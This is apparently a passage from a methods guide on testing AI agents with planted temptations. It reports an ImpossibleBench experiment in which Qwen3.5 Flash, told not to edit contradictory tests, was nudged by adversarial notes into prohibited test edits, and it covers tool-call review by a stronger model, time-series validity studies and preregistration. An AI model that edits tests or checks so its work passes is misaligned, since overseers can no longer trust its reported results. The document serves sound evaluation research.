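The experiment closest to a planted temptation used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems. Some of the problems have contradictory tests that no honest solution can pass. The agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, could submit code up to six times or report that the tests were inconsistent. It was told not to edit the tests. After each of the first five failures, it received either a neutral note or an adversarial one that encouraged a prohibited edit. The researchers ran each of 103 problems six times with the original tests and six times with contradictory ones. They excluded 18 episodes without a recorded outcome, which left 1,218.

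| Situation when the note arrived | Increase in rule violations, percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half the tests pass | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80 percent pass, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

These results are good evidence that the adversarial notes caused violations, and the neutral notes rule out interruption as the explanation. The evidence that timing matters is weaker. If the estimates after the first and fifth failures are roughly independent, their difference of 6.1 points has an interval from about −1 to 13. Agents that reach a fifth failure are also a selected group, because they have not yet solved the problem, reported it or been caught cheating. The contrast between nearly finished and mostly failing code is clearer, at 5.4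 points with an interval from about 1 to 9. None of these intervals accounts for the number of groups the researchers compared.

The notes explicitly encouraged a violation, while an exposed credit account only makes one possible, so the numbers may not apply to the shop. The pattern still suggests that the same temptation can have very different effects depending on the agent's situation at the time.

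The study's other experiments tested whether having a stronger model review an agent's tool calls helps. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing all time-related calls raised the task score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8), but reviewing calls to one tool that builds timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). In a simulated shop, the researchers checked their model-based estimates against direct tests of nine review policies. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine, and the direct estimate fell within the model-based interval for eight. All the tested agents used relatively small models, and the researchers call for tests on more capable ones.

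#### What the shop lacks

The method needs many completed tasks that do not affect one another, each with a final outcome. Each of the 1,218 episodes contains up to five randomized decisions, but Sawarni and colleagues treat the whole episode as the independent unit when they calculate uncertainty. Their standard error contains the factor $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of episodes, so it cannot be calculated from a single run because the denominator would be zero.

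The shop has one run, one message and no natural end. An experimenter could randomize small temptations within that run, as with the ten supplier messages, and use a randomization test. Learning how the effect varies with the agent's situation would require many shops or many short simulated tasks.

### Comparisons with randomized trials

Some researchers have tested interrupted time series analysis by applying it to only the treated group from a randomized trial and checking whether the result matches the trial's.

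*Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) used a 2008 Oregon lottery that let some people apply for Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. The time series covered 31 two-week periods before the lottery draws began and 41 after. The table shows the estimated change in emergency department visits per person over about 19 months.

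| Method | Change in visits |
|---|---|
| Randomized comparison of winners and losers | +0.10 |
| Interrupted time series, winners only | −0.28 |
| With an adjustment for flu | −0.29 |
| Aligned to the date on which each winner was notified | −0.23 |
| With a separate signup period | −0.07 |
| Simple difference between averages before and after | +0.04 |

Insurance increased visits, but the time series analysis found a large and statistically significant decrease. Even the crude comparison of averages came closer to the true effect. The time series analysis probably went wrong because people signed up for the lottery around the time they visited a hospital. Visits among future winners therefore rose before the draws, and the regression projected that the rise would continue.

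An experimenter would repeat this mistake by testing an agent because its violations had recently increased. Choosing the shop and the date at random would prevent it. Trying other statistical models is not enough, because three of the four regressions in Oregon produced similar wrong estimates.

Baicker and Svoronos suggest two checks that would have raised doubts. The first searches the whole series for its strongest break, which in Oregon came at the start of the signup period, not at the first draw. The second tests for breaks at many dates and found 11 significant ones before the draws and 6 after. Baicker and Svoronos consider a single series a viable candidate only if its strongest break falls at the intervention and the baseline has few other breaks.

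Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, reached a more favorable conclusion from eight trials of health services. In eight of nine comparisons, the 95 percent interval from the time series overlapped the one from the trial. However, overlap is a lenient standard, because intervals can overlap even when the estimates have opposite signs. In a trial of hospital chest pain units, the usual analysis estimated a change in admissions of +1.5 percentage points (−2.7 to 5.8), while the time series estimated −5.2 (−9.0 to −1.3). Fretheim and colleagues put more trust in the time series, because the trial analysis had ignored different trends in the two groups before the units opened.

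Only four of the trials had at least six time points both before and after the intervention, which the researchers regard as the minimum. In one of these four, the share of diabetes patients who met a blood sugar target stopped falling when their doctors began to receive educational messages, but the same thing happened among patients whose doctors received none. Nobody could explain the shared change, and without the control group the messages would have seemed to work.

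Interrupted time series analysis has a better record when it includes a comparison group. In *Examining the Internal Validity and Statistical Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, St. Clair, Cook and Hallberg compared schools in an experiment with schools outside it, using six measurements from before the program. Their estimates were extremely close to the experiment's. More time points helped only when they modeled the difference in trends correctly, and otherwise could increase the bias. *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* later reported three comparisons, finding no bias where the differences in trend were clear and easy to model, but mixed results where they were volatile.

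These studies disagree about how often a single series succeeds, but their failures have common causes. A single series is risky when researchers select units for their recent behavior, when the baseline has many breaks, or when something else can change at the same time as the intervention. A study of an agent in an open environment can easily have all three problems. None of the studies involved AI agents, but the comparison would be simple to repeat with them. An experimenter could tempt a random half of 40 simulated shops, estimate the average effect by comparing the two halves, and then analyze each tempted shop as though it were the only one.

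### Simulating the power

The kind of simulation that helps to choose the length of a run can also cover the random draw and the rest of the design. Bouwmeester and Jongerling used 500 simulated experiments for each estimate of power. For the shop, the steps would be:

1. Simulate untempted series with the level, drift, serial dependence and cycles of earlier runs. Include sudden breaks and compactions as often as they occurred in those runs.
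2. Draw an injection date by the planned rule and add an effect of the expected size and shape.
3. Analyze the series exactly as planned, including the choice of donor weights and the exclusion of disturbed days.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the p-value is 0.05 or less. If the true power is 80 percent, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points.
5. Repeat everything with an effect of zero. If the analysis finds an effect in much more than 5 percent of these series, it needs to be changed.
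6. Vary the size and speed of the effect, the length of the run and the number of shops until the power reaches 80 percent for the smallest effect that matters.

The effect in step 2 should come from trial runs or from a judgment about what would be harmful. A single trial run that happened to show a large effect would make the design look more powerful than it is.

### What to register beforehand

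The experimenter should publish the plan, or deposit it with someone independent, before the draw. The agent must not be able to read it. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* stresses that a randomization test assumes the researcher fixed the number of measurements in advance. For a planted temptation, the plan should contain:

- the claim under test, and the kinds of agents and runs it covers;
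- the main outcome, the time unit, and the version of any judge that scores it;
- the length of the run and the minimum number of days before and after the injection;
- the eligible dates and shops, and how the experimenter will draw from them;
- the full text of the tempting and neutral messages;
- the test statistic, the expected direction, the first day on which an effect could appear and the period over which to average it;
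- the baseline model, the donor pool, and the events that would disqualify a donor or exclude a day;
- the placebo tests, and the results that would lead the experimenter to withdraw a causal claim;
- the simulation code and the smallest effect that the design can detect 80 percent of the time;
- the conditions for stopping a dangerous run early, and how to analyze the data if that happens.
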